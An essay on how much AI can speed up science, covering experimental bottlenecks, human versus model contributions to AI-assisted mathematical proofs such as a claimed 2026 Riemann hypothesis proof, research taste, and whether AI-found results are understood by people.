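Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If thinking takes a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

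1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose thinking takes 60% of a project's time and experiments take the other 40%. If thinking became instant, the experiments would still take as long as before, so the project would run 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4). Making thinking ten times as fast would already make the project about 2.2 times as fast, so any large further gain would have to come from changing the experiments.

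| Change | Time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking ten times as fast | 46% | 2.2 times |
| Thinking infinitely fast | 40% | 2.5 times |
| The same, with each experiment twice as fast | 20% | 5 times |
| The same, with only a quarter as many experiments | 5% | 20 times |

The last row shows the weak point in the usual argument, which is that the limit of 2.5 assumes the project needs the same experiments as before. Better thinking may make some of them unnecessary.

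Money saved on thinking can also go to experiments, as in Jones's model of a laboratory with a fixed budget. If thinking had taken 60% of the budget and now cost nothing, the laboratory could spend 2.5 times as much on experiments. If the experiments then ran 2.5 times as fast, the total speed-up would be 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25. Extra money can speed up experiments when the laboratory can buy more robots, but not when it has to wait for a mouse to age.

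Dario Amodei, who expects AI to compress many decades of biology into a few years, has urged economists to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence". Jones's answer depends mainly on how many research tasks AI can do. Machines and materials account for about a third of research spending. If all of these inputs became infinitely productive while people kept all their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If only half of them did, because the rest are buildings, materials and instruments, it would be 1.44 times as fast. If all of them did and machines also took over a quarter of researchers' tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast, and if machines took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. That last figure is an upper limit that no real laboratory would reach, because it assumes that even telescopes and centrifuges become infinitely good.

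These numbers depend on how badly one slow task holds back the rest. Jones bases his assumption about this on a study of hundreds of fields, but that study examined differences between people, and machines may behave differently. The history of scientific instruments partly supports his assumption. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences compares AI to the telescope and the microscope to show how much it could transform science. Jones uses the same instruments to argue for caution, because they surpassed human eyesight almost without limit and the overall rate of progress did not rise to match.

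### The case for more testing capacity

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: asking a question, finding an idea, designing something specific to try, and testing it. In their model, a team's productivity is the product of its productivity at each stage. If a proposed design has a chance γ of working and a scientist can run δ tests per week, the team needs 1/γ tests on average, which take 1/(γδ) weeks.

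If one molecule in 1,000 works and the team tests ten a week, it needs 100 weeks on average. A model that raises the success rate to one in 100 would cut this to ten weeks, as would robots that ran 100 tests a week. With both, the search would take one week. Because these gains multiply, it is reasonable to treat better predictions as having no ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law while a team is working through a long list of candidates. Once the first or second candidate usually works, a better model can save little more time, and the time a single test takes becomes the limit.

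In their 2023 paper, Agrawal and colleagues argue that much of AI's benefit may never arrive without heavy investment in testing, because a shortage of tests does more harm when there are many good hypotheses to test. They also show that faster tests change how a laboratory should search. Suppose it has 20 candidates, each with a 10% chance of working. Testing one at a time and stopping at the first success takes about nine tests on average, 11 fewer than testing them all. If each test takes a year, that is about nine years, so the laboratory will probably pay to test all 20 at once. If each test takes a day, it can test one at a time, save money and learn from each failure before choosing the next candidate.

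A laboratory can therefore get stuck with slow tests in large batches when fast tests in sequence would serve it better. Other people benefit from its discoveries without paying for them, so it has too little reason to invest in switching. Agrawal and colleagues think this justifies public funding. In 2023, for instance, Canada's government made one of its largest research grants ever to a project on self-driving laboratories.

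### What scientists never wrote down

Bisht and colleagues doubt that more computing power or better tools will be enough, because the written record of science leaves out much of what scientists know. Their example is the search for a solid that lets lithium ions through easily and could replace the liquid in a battery. Experienced researchers know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products, when a high conductivity reading comes from the shape of the sample, and which families of materials several groups have tried and quietly given up on. Little of this appears in papers, so a model trained on every paper may recommend a material that specialists abandoned years ago.

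Failed experiments are often missing from the published record too, because journals prefer positive results. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which chemists trained a model on failed reactions from old laboratory notebooks. The model then predicted the conditions needed to make new crystals better than experienced chemists did. Bisht and colleagues also cite simulated investigations in which language models could extend known results but regularly missed signs that a hypothesis was wrong. Finished papers seldom show how researchers gave up an earlier idea.

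A third complaint is that training on human preferences pulls models towards accepted opinion. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two fields of natural science, the answers were very similar. The researchers fear that in battery research, models will keep suggesting familiar families of materials. They also argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded the crystal pattern Dan Shechtman saw in 1982, which accepted theory ruled out. But many human experts rejected it too, and Shechtman waited 29 years for his Nobel Prize. Consensus can mislead anyone, and AI would make this danger worse mainly if every laboratory relied on similar models.

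Bisht and colleagues accept that AI systems are already useful partners for scientists and that autonomous discovery is easier in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean reports an error within seconds. For a battery material, a calculation that takes hours gives only a rough indication of stability, and making the material can take months. They argue that better tools can't fix the problem, citing a finding that the underlying model explained 41% of the variation in agents' success on scientific tasks, while the tools and procedures around it explained only 1.5%. The same finding also suggests that better models could help a great deal, and models have been improving quickly.

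The 2016 study suggests a remedy for the missing failures. A self-driving laboratory can record every attempt, including those that no journal would publish. Its experiments can also reveal some unwritten knowledge, for example that a recipe works with one supplier's powder but fails with another's. This helps only in laboratories that have the robots, and the companies that own such records may not share them.

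Simulation is another way to ease this limit, and Bisht and colleagues themselves recommend training AI scientists in simulated experiments. A model can make thousands of mistakes there using only computing time. However, a simulator contains only what its programmers understood, so an agent can use it to learn how to investigate but not to discover a fact about nature that its equations leave out. Where the equations are well known but hard to solve, as in much of chemistry, more compute can replace some experiments, but biologists have no comparable equations for a whole human body.

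Choosing experiments well, as King's robot Adam did, saves time in every field, but some waits will remain. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia ten years later, doctors have to follow patients for ten years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome. AI might find such a sign in existing medical records, but researchers would first have to check it against patients whose outcomes they already know.

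## How much of the insight still comes from people

Mathematics is the clearest place to see what compute can do because it doesn't depend on slow experiments. But people chose the mathematical problems that models solved in 2026, wrote the prompts, and usually decided which outputs to pursue. If they also supplied the crucial ideas, an institute that rented the same chips without hiring such people would discover much less.

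### Taking a person out

One way to measure a person's contribution is to estimate what the same model, with the same compute, would have found without them. The person may have chosen the problem, given hints, judged partial results or checked the answer, and some of these may have mattered more than others. Choosing a famous problem adds almost nothing, because someone else would soon have given it to the model, but the choice of an obscure one may be essential if nobody else would have thought to ask.

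Suppose, for illustration, that an expert and a model have these chances of solving a problem within a year:

| Who works on it | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Expert alone | 1% |
| Model alone | 2% |
| Both together | 40% |

Taking away the expert lowers the chance of a discovery by 38 percentage points, and taking away the model lowers it by 39. These drops add up to 77 points, nearly twice the chance the expert and model have together, because each depends on the other. A joint discovery would probably have failed if either had been missing, so nobody can say what percentage of it was human.

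An expert's contribution can also shrink because the model improves, even if the expert gives the same hints. If a new model could solve the problem 35% of the time without the hints, and still succeeded 40% of the time with them, the hints would add only five percentage points.

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they would produce no insight without earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Tim Gowers's observation that OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he would not credit the solution itself to any human. But Andrew Wiles also relied on other people's mathematics to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. For an institute choosing between chips and scientists, the expertise that matters is what someone has to supply afresh for each discovery, since any number of people can already use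 the expertise in published papers at once.

That expertise can be hard to see from outside. If a company pays number theorists to write training problems, an amateur who later types a one-line prompt benefits from their work. METR's warning that a generic request can hide expertise applies here. A short prompt shows that the user added little, but not how much specialist work went into the model or its tools.

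### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most important recent case and one of the hardest to judge. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. Because every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, the function also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, and so it contains information about the primes.

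Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and studied where it equals zero. It has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 he proposed that all the others have a real part of 1/2.

The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below x, and each zero adds a wave to its error. If the zero's real part is β, the wave grows roughly like x^β. When every β is 1/2, the error stays close to the square root of x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The estimate is about 38,000 too high, which is well below a million, the square root of a trillion. A single zero with a real part of 0.9 would eventually cause far larger errors.

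*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) states that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Levent Alpöge's claimed proof also covers a more general version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

### The AI results that came first

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a different result about the same function. Someone who was not a mathematician, according to METR's August note, had asked an unreleased Claude model to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed to prove it, but in the attempt raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

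By the counterfactual test, the person who wrote that prompt contributed little mathematics. Anthropic says the model recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings, and that two specialists, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman, then examined them.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that the real parts of all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are at most some fixed number below 1. Human experts have since worked through the proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes one mathematician who called the implications "staggering".

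Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with what he calls a Stepanov determinant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, identifies this as a result OpenAI announced that day. The name refers to a method for proving a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. This relative limits how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. For instance, if the numbers wrap round at 101, the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 must have between 81 and 121 solutions.

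Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions by building a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 1,200 has at most 1,200 roots, counting a root that repeats ten times as ten. If every solution is a root that repeats ten times, there can be at most 120 solutions. The number of times a root repeats is called its multiplicity, and higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit for the same degree.

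Mathematicians recognise a repeated root of a polynomial by checking that the slope there is also zero. For example, (x − 3)² and its slope are both zero at 3. The original Riemann hypothesis is about ordinary whole numbers, which have no slope, so the method needed a substitute for multiplicity.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic. He says he had hoped since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He also says he recognised one of OpenAI's October results at once as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. In the note announcing the proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he was already trying to combine two very different ideas from a simpler "toy setting". He guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem, and after that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced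 me".

Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Claude suggested making the chain about as long as the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum that runs to a million would use around a thousand lifts. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

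By 16 November they had a proof of the general version, and Alpöge announced it on 20 November. He published it only in Lean, because a written version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers counted 175,187 files, which contained about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Because computers checked the 17 million lines of code, human experts had to check only one short statement.

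Alpöge's choice of problem mattered little, because the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, but his other contributions probably mattered a lot. Quanta Magazine says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

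In the August attempt, a Claude model without a specialist guiding it failed to prove the hypothesis. About three months later, a Claude model working with a specialist succeeded. The specialist's help could explain the difference, but so could OpenAI's October results, which the later model could build on, or any improvement in the model or increase in compute.

The other evidence is mostly Alpöge's own account. He has reasons both to praise Claude, since he works for Anthropic, and to emphasise his own part as a mathematician, so it isn't clear which way any bias would go. Outsiders can't repeat the work because he used a model that Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes as internal. He also hasn't published the conversations or disclosed how much compute the work took. If Claude made thousands of failed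 attempts at each step, his hints may have mattered mainly by narrowing the search, and more compute might have replaced them.

Experts can't yet settle the matter by reading the proof. One told Quanta Magazine that only the Lean code gave them any reason to take Alpöge's description seriously. Until someone works out which ideas the proof really depends on, nobody can say with confidence who supplied them. (De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof nobody can follow is an "empty triumph", but that is a separate question.)

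Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). On a first look, the proof appears to draw on much of modern number theory, which would fit a new connection better than a new type of mathematics. If the chain of lifts is as important as Alpöge says, a model supplied at least part of that connection.

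On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced their proof that an unforced fluid can blow up. AI did much of the work, but people had supplied more of the strategy this time. According to Tao, the proof follows one of the paths experts had expected, which is to compute an approximate solution that keeps the same shape as it shrinks, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby.

### The cheapest network

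Three days after the Riemann announcement, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total length or cost, such as the routes that join a group of towns with the least cable.

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. An easy way to find one is to sort the links from cheapest to most expensive, then take each in turn unless it would close a loop. But sorting a million links takes about 20 million comparisons, and doubling the number of links more than doubles the work. A linear-time algorithm would only double it. Computer scientists have had a linear-time algorithm that relies on random choices since 1995, but for decades nobody could find one that works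 without them.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson relays a statement from three researchers that the main ideas in their argument were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers say they verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Researchers normally gain by claiming ideas as their own, so this statement is better evidence that people contributed little than a similar one from an AI company would be.

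If that account is accurate, this proof hardly needed the kind of hints that may have been essential to the Riemann proof. The problem was well known, so people added little by choosing it. Checking the algorithm still mattered, since an unverified one is of little use, but many other specialists could have done it. Simplifying the argument probably helped readers more than it helped the discovery.

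Other papers on related problems from the same month show how widely the human share varies:

| Paper | What its authors say AI did |
|---|---|
| Khanna, Putterman and Song | Generated the main ideas |
| *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) | Helped develop the ideas behind two theorems, through discussion |
| *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) | Helped develop some proofs and draft the text |
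| *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) | Helped with the writing only |

All four groups had access to some version of GPT-6 Astra, so the model alone doesn't determine how much people contribute. The problems and the researchers' habits differ too. Disclosures are also unreliable. About half of new mathematics papers now report some use of AI, but Johannes Schmitt, who helped write a declaration on AI in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that some authors don't report it truthfully.

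### Research taste

Even if models can supply main ideas, people may still have to decide which ideas deserve attention. Researchers call this skill taste. It includes choosing questions, sensing which approach will work, and recognising that a partial result matters, as Alpöge says he did with OpenAI's partial result.

Tao thinks AI has made ideas easy to produce, so the scarce skill is now judging them. If a model already writes more proposals overnight than a specialist can read in a year, a better way of choosing among them would be far more useful than another 10,000. Lean can't make that choice because it only checks whether a proof is correct.

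*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a 2026 lecture in which Tao called for less emphasis on being first to prove something. He wants mathematicians to give more weight to explaining and refereeing results, and to finding the "right proof rather than its first proof". The mathematician Kit Yates argues similarly in Live Science that mathematicians have to rethink how they assess which questions and answers matter, with humans at the centre.

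Taste also affects how people want a problem solved. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the question would not transform weather forecasting, because engineers already know well what their methods can do. He valued the problem more for the progress that work on it could start, and he feared that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil it for that purpose. OpenAI's proof has not entirely confirmed this fear, since Lei and Ren found two of its ideas worth reusing. But rewarding a system only for settling the question would not steer it toward a proof that helps other mathematicians.

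Michael Nielsen's examples of ideas that came late suggest that a lack of taste is not always the reason for the delay. Natural selection had to wait for evidence about the Earth's age, which better judgement could not have supplied. Poincaré already had the main principles of special relativity, but many more ideas would not have helped him much while he still assumed that a force squeezes moving objects. Compute can help produce a missing derivation, but when the main principles are already known, someone has to see which assumption to drop.

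A model might learn to do that too. A week after the proof was announced, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compared Alpöge's proof to Move 37, which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Commentators first took the move for a mistake. Choosing it was a matter of taste, because no player or program can calculate every continuation of a Go game. The clear result of each game helped AlphaGo develop this judgement, as it did for AlphaGo Zero.

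Research questions can seldom be judged so quickly. Developers could train a model to predict which old results later researchers used most, but the model would partly learn what was fashionable. Still, Wolfram found that a simple mechanical rule picks out the named theorems of basic logic, which suggests that some of what people call taste follows patterns a machine can learn.

Current models show some taste, but not reliably. In August, Claude offered to write up its by-product as a paper, so it could tell that the result was worth reporting even though the user hadn't asked for it. According to Anthropic, Claude was sceptical of the finding at first. Agents in the HAWK project and the Kirgis study gave up on good ideas too early. But if the chain of lifts was Claude's idea, its judgement about approaches can sometimes be excellent.

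### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test is to run the same model on the same problem with different amounts of human help. For the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic could take the model Alpöge used and block its access to anything published after 6 October. Some runs would get only the statement of the problem, some would also get his idea about the toy setting, and some would have a number theorist guiding the model throughout. Every run would need the same amount of compute, because otherwise the effect of extra compute could be mistaken for the effect of human help.

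If the model could find a proof unaided one time in ten, Anthropic would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and each run might be very expensive. Anthropic would also have to keep the old model, because the training data for later models will probably include discussion of the proof.

Smaller experiments on unpublished problems would be cheaper and could cover many fields. Researchers could randomly assign amateurs and specialists to work with the same model and budget, then compare how many problems each group solved. If specialists did much better, researchers could use their transcripts to tell whether the advantage came from giving hints or from recognising when the model was on the right track. Liam Price's success with Erdős #1196 shows that an amateur working with a model can sometimes succeed, and this comparison would show how often.

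Testing taste requires a different experiment, because the people running it can't supply the questions. A group of mathematicians and an AI system could each propose 100 questions, and a laboratory could spend the same compute on every one. After several years, other mathematicians would report which answers they had used in their own work, without knowing who or what had proposed each question.

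## Results that nobody understands

Suppose models needed no hints, and people only had to choose the questions. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) describe an oracle that answers every question correctly. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus or a proof that a computer can check, but it never explains why its answers are right, and people may be unable to work that out. Heidari and Mohseni think people should use the answers. But nobody would know why the vaccine works or be able to continue the oracle's work if it stopped answering.

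A small example shows the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why. Adding the odd numbers in order always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The oracle could confirm that this never fails. The reason is that an L-shaped border along two sides of a square of tiles makes the next larger square, and each border needs two more tiles than the one before. Anyone who sees this can use the idea elsewhere. For example, adding layers to a cube in the same way gives 1 + 7 + 19 = 27.

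The essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives an example from the history of algebra. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that equations of degree five have no general formula of the kind that solves quadratics. Évariste Galois then worked out which equations do have one by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

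Scientists can have a similar problem with predictions. *A new kind of science* (Hansen and Succi, 2026) reports that many scientists don't think AlphaFold solved protein folding, because it predicts a protein's final shape but gives little information about how the chain folds into it. Researchers may need to know the whole folding path to treat some neurological diseases.

### When to hand a task to a machine

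Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so their argument doesn't depend on the flaws of current models. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is lasting, shared human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends. No single person has to understand everything, but members of the scientific community must be able to explain and challenge results, keep the skills to do so without depending on a particular AI system, and teach those skills to the next generation.

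They give three reasons. Understanding is valuable in itself. It helps people notice and correct failures, including those of the AI systems they rely on. And a society can't really decide together what to do about things it can't contest. The second reason should persuade even someone who cares only about results, since a system that has been right a million times may still go wrong in a new field.

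From this aim they derive a two-part test for delegating a research task to AI:

1. The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
2. Accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Which research tasks AI can take over depends on where the understanding comes from. In a literature review it comes mostly from putting the findings together, so AI can search for papers and screen them. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people being studied is the method, so replacing the researcher changes the research. Because nobody can observe whether a scientist thought about a result before asking a model, Heidari and Mohseni want examiners and reviewers to test whether people can defend their work without AI.

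Their own paper is an example. They disclose that Claude suggested most of the wording of the two-part test and identified four of the main objections to their principle. By their standard, this is acceptable as long as they can defend every claim themselves.

They also propose separate labels for "verified" and "understood" findings. A finding is verified once it has passed a check that the community accepts, such as a replication or a Lean proof. It is understood only when people can also explain, defend and contest it. A paper would have to state whether anyone can explain an AI-found result, and later papers that relied on an unexplained result would have to say so. Without the second rule, a hundred papers could rely on one unexplained theorem and all appear to be understood.

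### Delay, trust and loss

The most serious objection is that if AI could cure a disease years sooner, patients could die waiting for scientists to understand the cure. Heidari and Mohseni answer that patients needn't wait. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and the same is still true of lithium. A new drug that succeeds in trials could go to patients with the label "verified" while research into its mechanism continued. When the stakes are exceptional, a democratic process could also suspend the first part of the test for the research itself.

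This answer is good for a finished drug but weaker for the research that leads to it. Ordinary diseases kill many people every year but don't count as an exceptional emergency, and a democratic decision also takes time. Heidari and Mohseni admit that some cost remains, because money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent on finding new ones.

Other critics point out that scientists already trust results they can't check. A biologist may rely on a statistical method without being able to derive it. Heidari and Mohseni reply that some statistician can derive it and colleagues can question that statistician, whereas nobody understands the oracle's answers. The philosopher Ortmann argues that proven reliability is enough for trust. Heidari and Mohseni accept that it may be enough for knowledge, but they say it isn't enough for understanding. An engineer who only needs a formula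 to be right could reasonably side with Ortmann.

A language model, unlike the oracle, can answer questions about its work. If it can also explain and criticise claims, perhaps it should count as a member of the scientific community, and what it understands should count as part of what the community understands. Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out membership, but they say that science serves human ends, so understanding that no human shares would not achieve the aim of science. They add that current AI systems can't answer for their claims as scientists do, because these systems have no reputation to lose and the profession can't punish them.

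The first part of that reply will convince only people who already agree that the understanding has to be human. Their argument about independent checks persuades more people, because someone can regard an AI system as a colleague and still not want it to be the only judge of its own work. They concede that this argument would weaken if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims.

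Finally, scientists lose understanding all the time. Few could do by hand the calculations that their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when one group gave up a skill, specialists or toolmakers usually kept it. In addition, earlier tools automated single steps, while AI can do the whole job, including the criticism that would reveal its mistakes.

The four-colour theorem, proved by computer in the 1970s, says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. The computer checked more cases than any person could, but mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy. An AI proof may have no strategy that anyone understands.

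### Designs that people can generalise

It is hard to say whether anyone understands a result without a way to recognise understanding. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, take one from the philosopher Henk de Regt. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise "without performing exact calculations". For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving particles can tell, without solving any equations, that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside.

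Krenn, a physicist, writes programs that design experiments. One of them found a new way to entangle particles of light, so that measurements on them are linked, but his group usually needed weeks to work out why such a design worked. De Regt's idea led the group to build Theseus, a program they introduced in 2021. It represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes everything the design doesn't need. What remains is usually simple enough for a physicist to understand at once.

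In one case, Theseus designed a way to produce entangled particles that each have two possible states, along with a signal that the attempt had worked. The researchers immediately saw the underlying structure and extended the design to particles with more states. They could use the idea in a new setting, which is what de Regt's criterion requires.

Another of Krenn's AI systems found more than a dozen designs for gravitational wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space. In theory, these designs should be more sensitive than those that hundreds of researchers developed over decades. The physicists could calculate how each design would perform, but after half a year of analysis they still couldn't say why the designs worked. Heidari and Mohseni would call these designs verified but not understood.

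Theseus suggests that developers can make results easier to understand by rewarding simplicity, but a short answer can still be baffling. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is only three lines long, and mathematicians could check it long before they could explain it.

De Regt's criterion doesn't mention human minds, so an AI system could in principle meet it. But a computer can do exact calculations so easily that it is hard to tell when it has reached a conclusion without them. Krenn and Champion therefore turn the criterion into a teaching test, in which a system shows that it understands something by getting a student to understand it. They acknowledge that this test is too slow to use on a large scale.

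### Interpreters of superior minds

In Chiang (2000), a story in Nature, no human has submitted original research to a journal for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now do the science and share it directly between their brains. Journals print translations into human language, which puzzle even the most brilliant humans. Some human scientists have left the field, and the rest practise "hermeneutics", or interpretation. They decipher metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart to learn the principles behind them, and try to work out from a distance what metahuman laboratories are doing.

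All three kinds of work now have real counterparts. Mathematicians are deciphering the Riemann proof, which Alpöge released only as computer code. Krenn's group spent half a year studying detector designs as if they were alien devices. Outsiders have to guess at the methods of unreleased models from the results that companies choose to publish.

Interpretation is also less strange than it sounds. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, calls Chiang's world "oddly familiar". Biologists try to work out how cells operate without help from a designer, and programmers often have to make sense of code that someone else wrote. Letovsky, whose doctoral research analysed what programmers said aloud while maintaining software, hopes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that lessons from that work will help people understand AI proofs.

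However, nobody has shown that any AI result is permanently beyond human understanding. In Chiang's story, the most important feature is that humans can't catch up, because a person can become a metahuman only through gene therapy before the brain begins to form. People can also ask a model for a simpler explanation, which Chiang's humans can't do with metahumans.

Terence Tao's "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample on his blog, What's new, shows what understanding such a result involves. The bare formulas seemed to him a "massive miracle", so he looked for a separate reason for each of three properties: the map can be reversed locally, it can't be reversed globally, and it acts on ordinary three-dimensional coordinates. His idea of multiplying polynomials explains the first two.

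For the third, Tao still had to calculate. In a key step, the equations cb² = 1 and bc = 1 have only one solution, b = c = 1, although a standard theorem allows up to six. Any extra solutions would have spoiled the construction. Tao could check this part but not fully explain it. He disclosed that he had discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

By de Regt's standard, Tao's explanation adds understanding. A reader who has only the formulas must calculate to find that three points land in the same place, but the explanation lets the reader expect three, one for each linear factor of a typical cubic. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, 2026) explains less, because it accounts for which products of x, y and z appear in the formulas but not for their coefficients.

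Chiang's narrator defends interpretation against the charge that it wastes time, like studying how to smelt bronze when steel tools are available. He answers that interpretation adds to human knowledge, and that humans may notice uses that metahumans overlook. Krenn's group did something similar when it extended the design Theseus produced beyond the problem the group had set.

### The first two weeks of explaining the Riemann proof

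The Riemann proof is a much larger test of interpretation. Soon after its release, Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett reports. Alpöge (2026), who discovered the proof, promised in his announcement to do his best to understand the argument and explain it to others. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted his claim of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke, and puts the true length at 60,000.

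Soon afterwards, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof from 17 million lines of Lean to about 76,000 in five days (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). They also made a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Meanwhile Rubinstein, a number theorist, wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems.

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), describes the argument in three steps. First, long chains of theta lifts limit how high certain weighted sums over primes can go. The limit holds across ranges from some large number Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to a million. Second, a zero with a real part above 1/2 would conflict with that limit, so none exists. Third, the nontrivial zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 1/2,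 so none has a real part below 1/2 either.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well, but the first is harder, and the early explanations don't fully cover it. Rubinstein's guide reduces the main bound to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation but leaves out a crucial arithmetic bound. So within two weeks people could explain why the main bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but these accounts didn't yet explain why the bound holds. Labelling the proof "verified" or "understood" is too coarse to describe that progress, and it would be more useful to specify which steps people can explain.

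### Whether explanations can keep up

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides the life of a proof into five stages. Someone finds it, checks it and writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb it into their own work, and eventually it enters the textbooks in its best form. AI has greatly sped up finding and checking proofs, so Tao expects a backlog at the later stages.

Terence Tao calls AI's record at explaining proofs "decidedly mixed". The grammar is nearly perfect, but models often explain trivial steps at length and rush the new ideas, or even obscure them. Better writing could cause a different problem. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. A model may remove these signs and make every step look equally easy. As a young man, Tao filled a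 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, are much more pessimistic. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and generalising it. This process needs human attention, which is scarce, so they call OpenAI's release of 722 papers "industrial pollution". A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) calls it "monumental and thankless" to turn even one AI proof of more than 100 pages into a proper article. If each of the 722 papers took a specialist a month to understand, the whole set would take one specialist about 60 years.

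People were shortening and explaining the Riemann proof within days, which counts against the claim that such proofs are "dead logical artifacts". But that proof settled the most famous problem in mathematics, and a proof about an obscure inequality won't attract as many volunteers.

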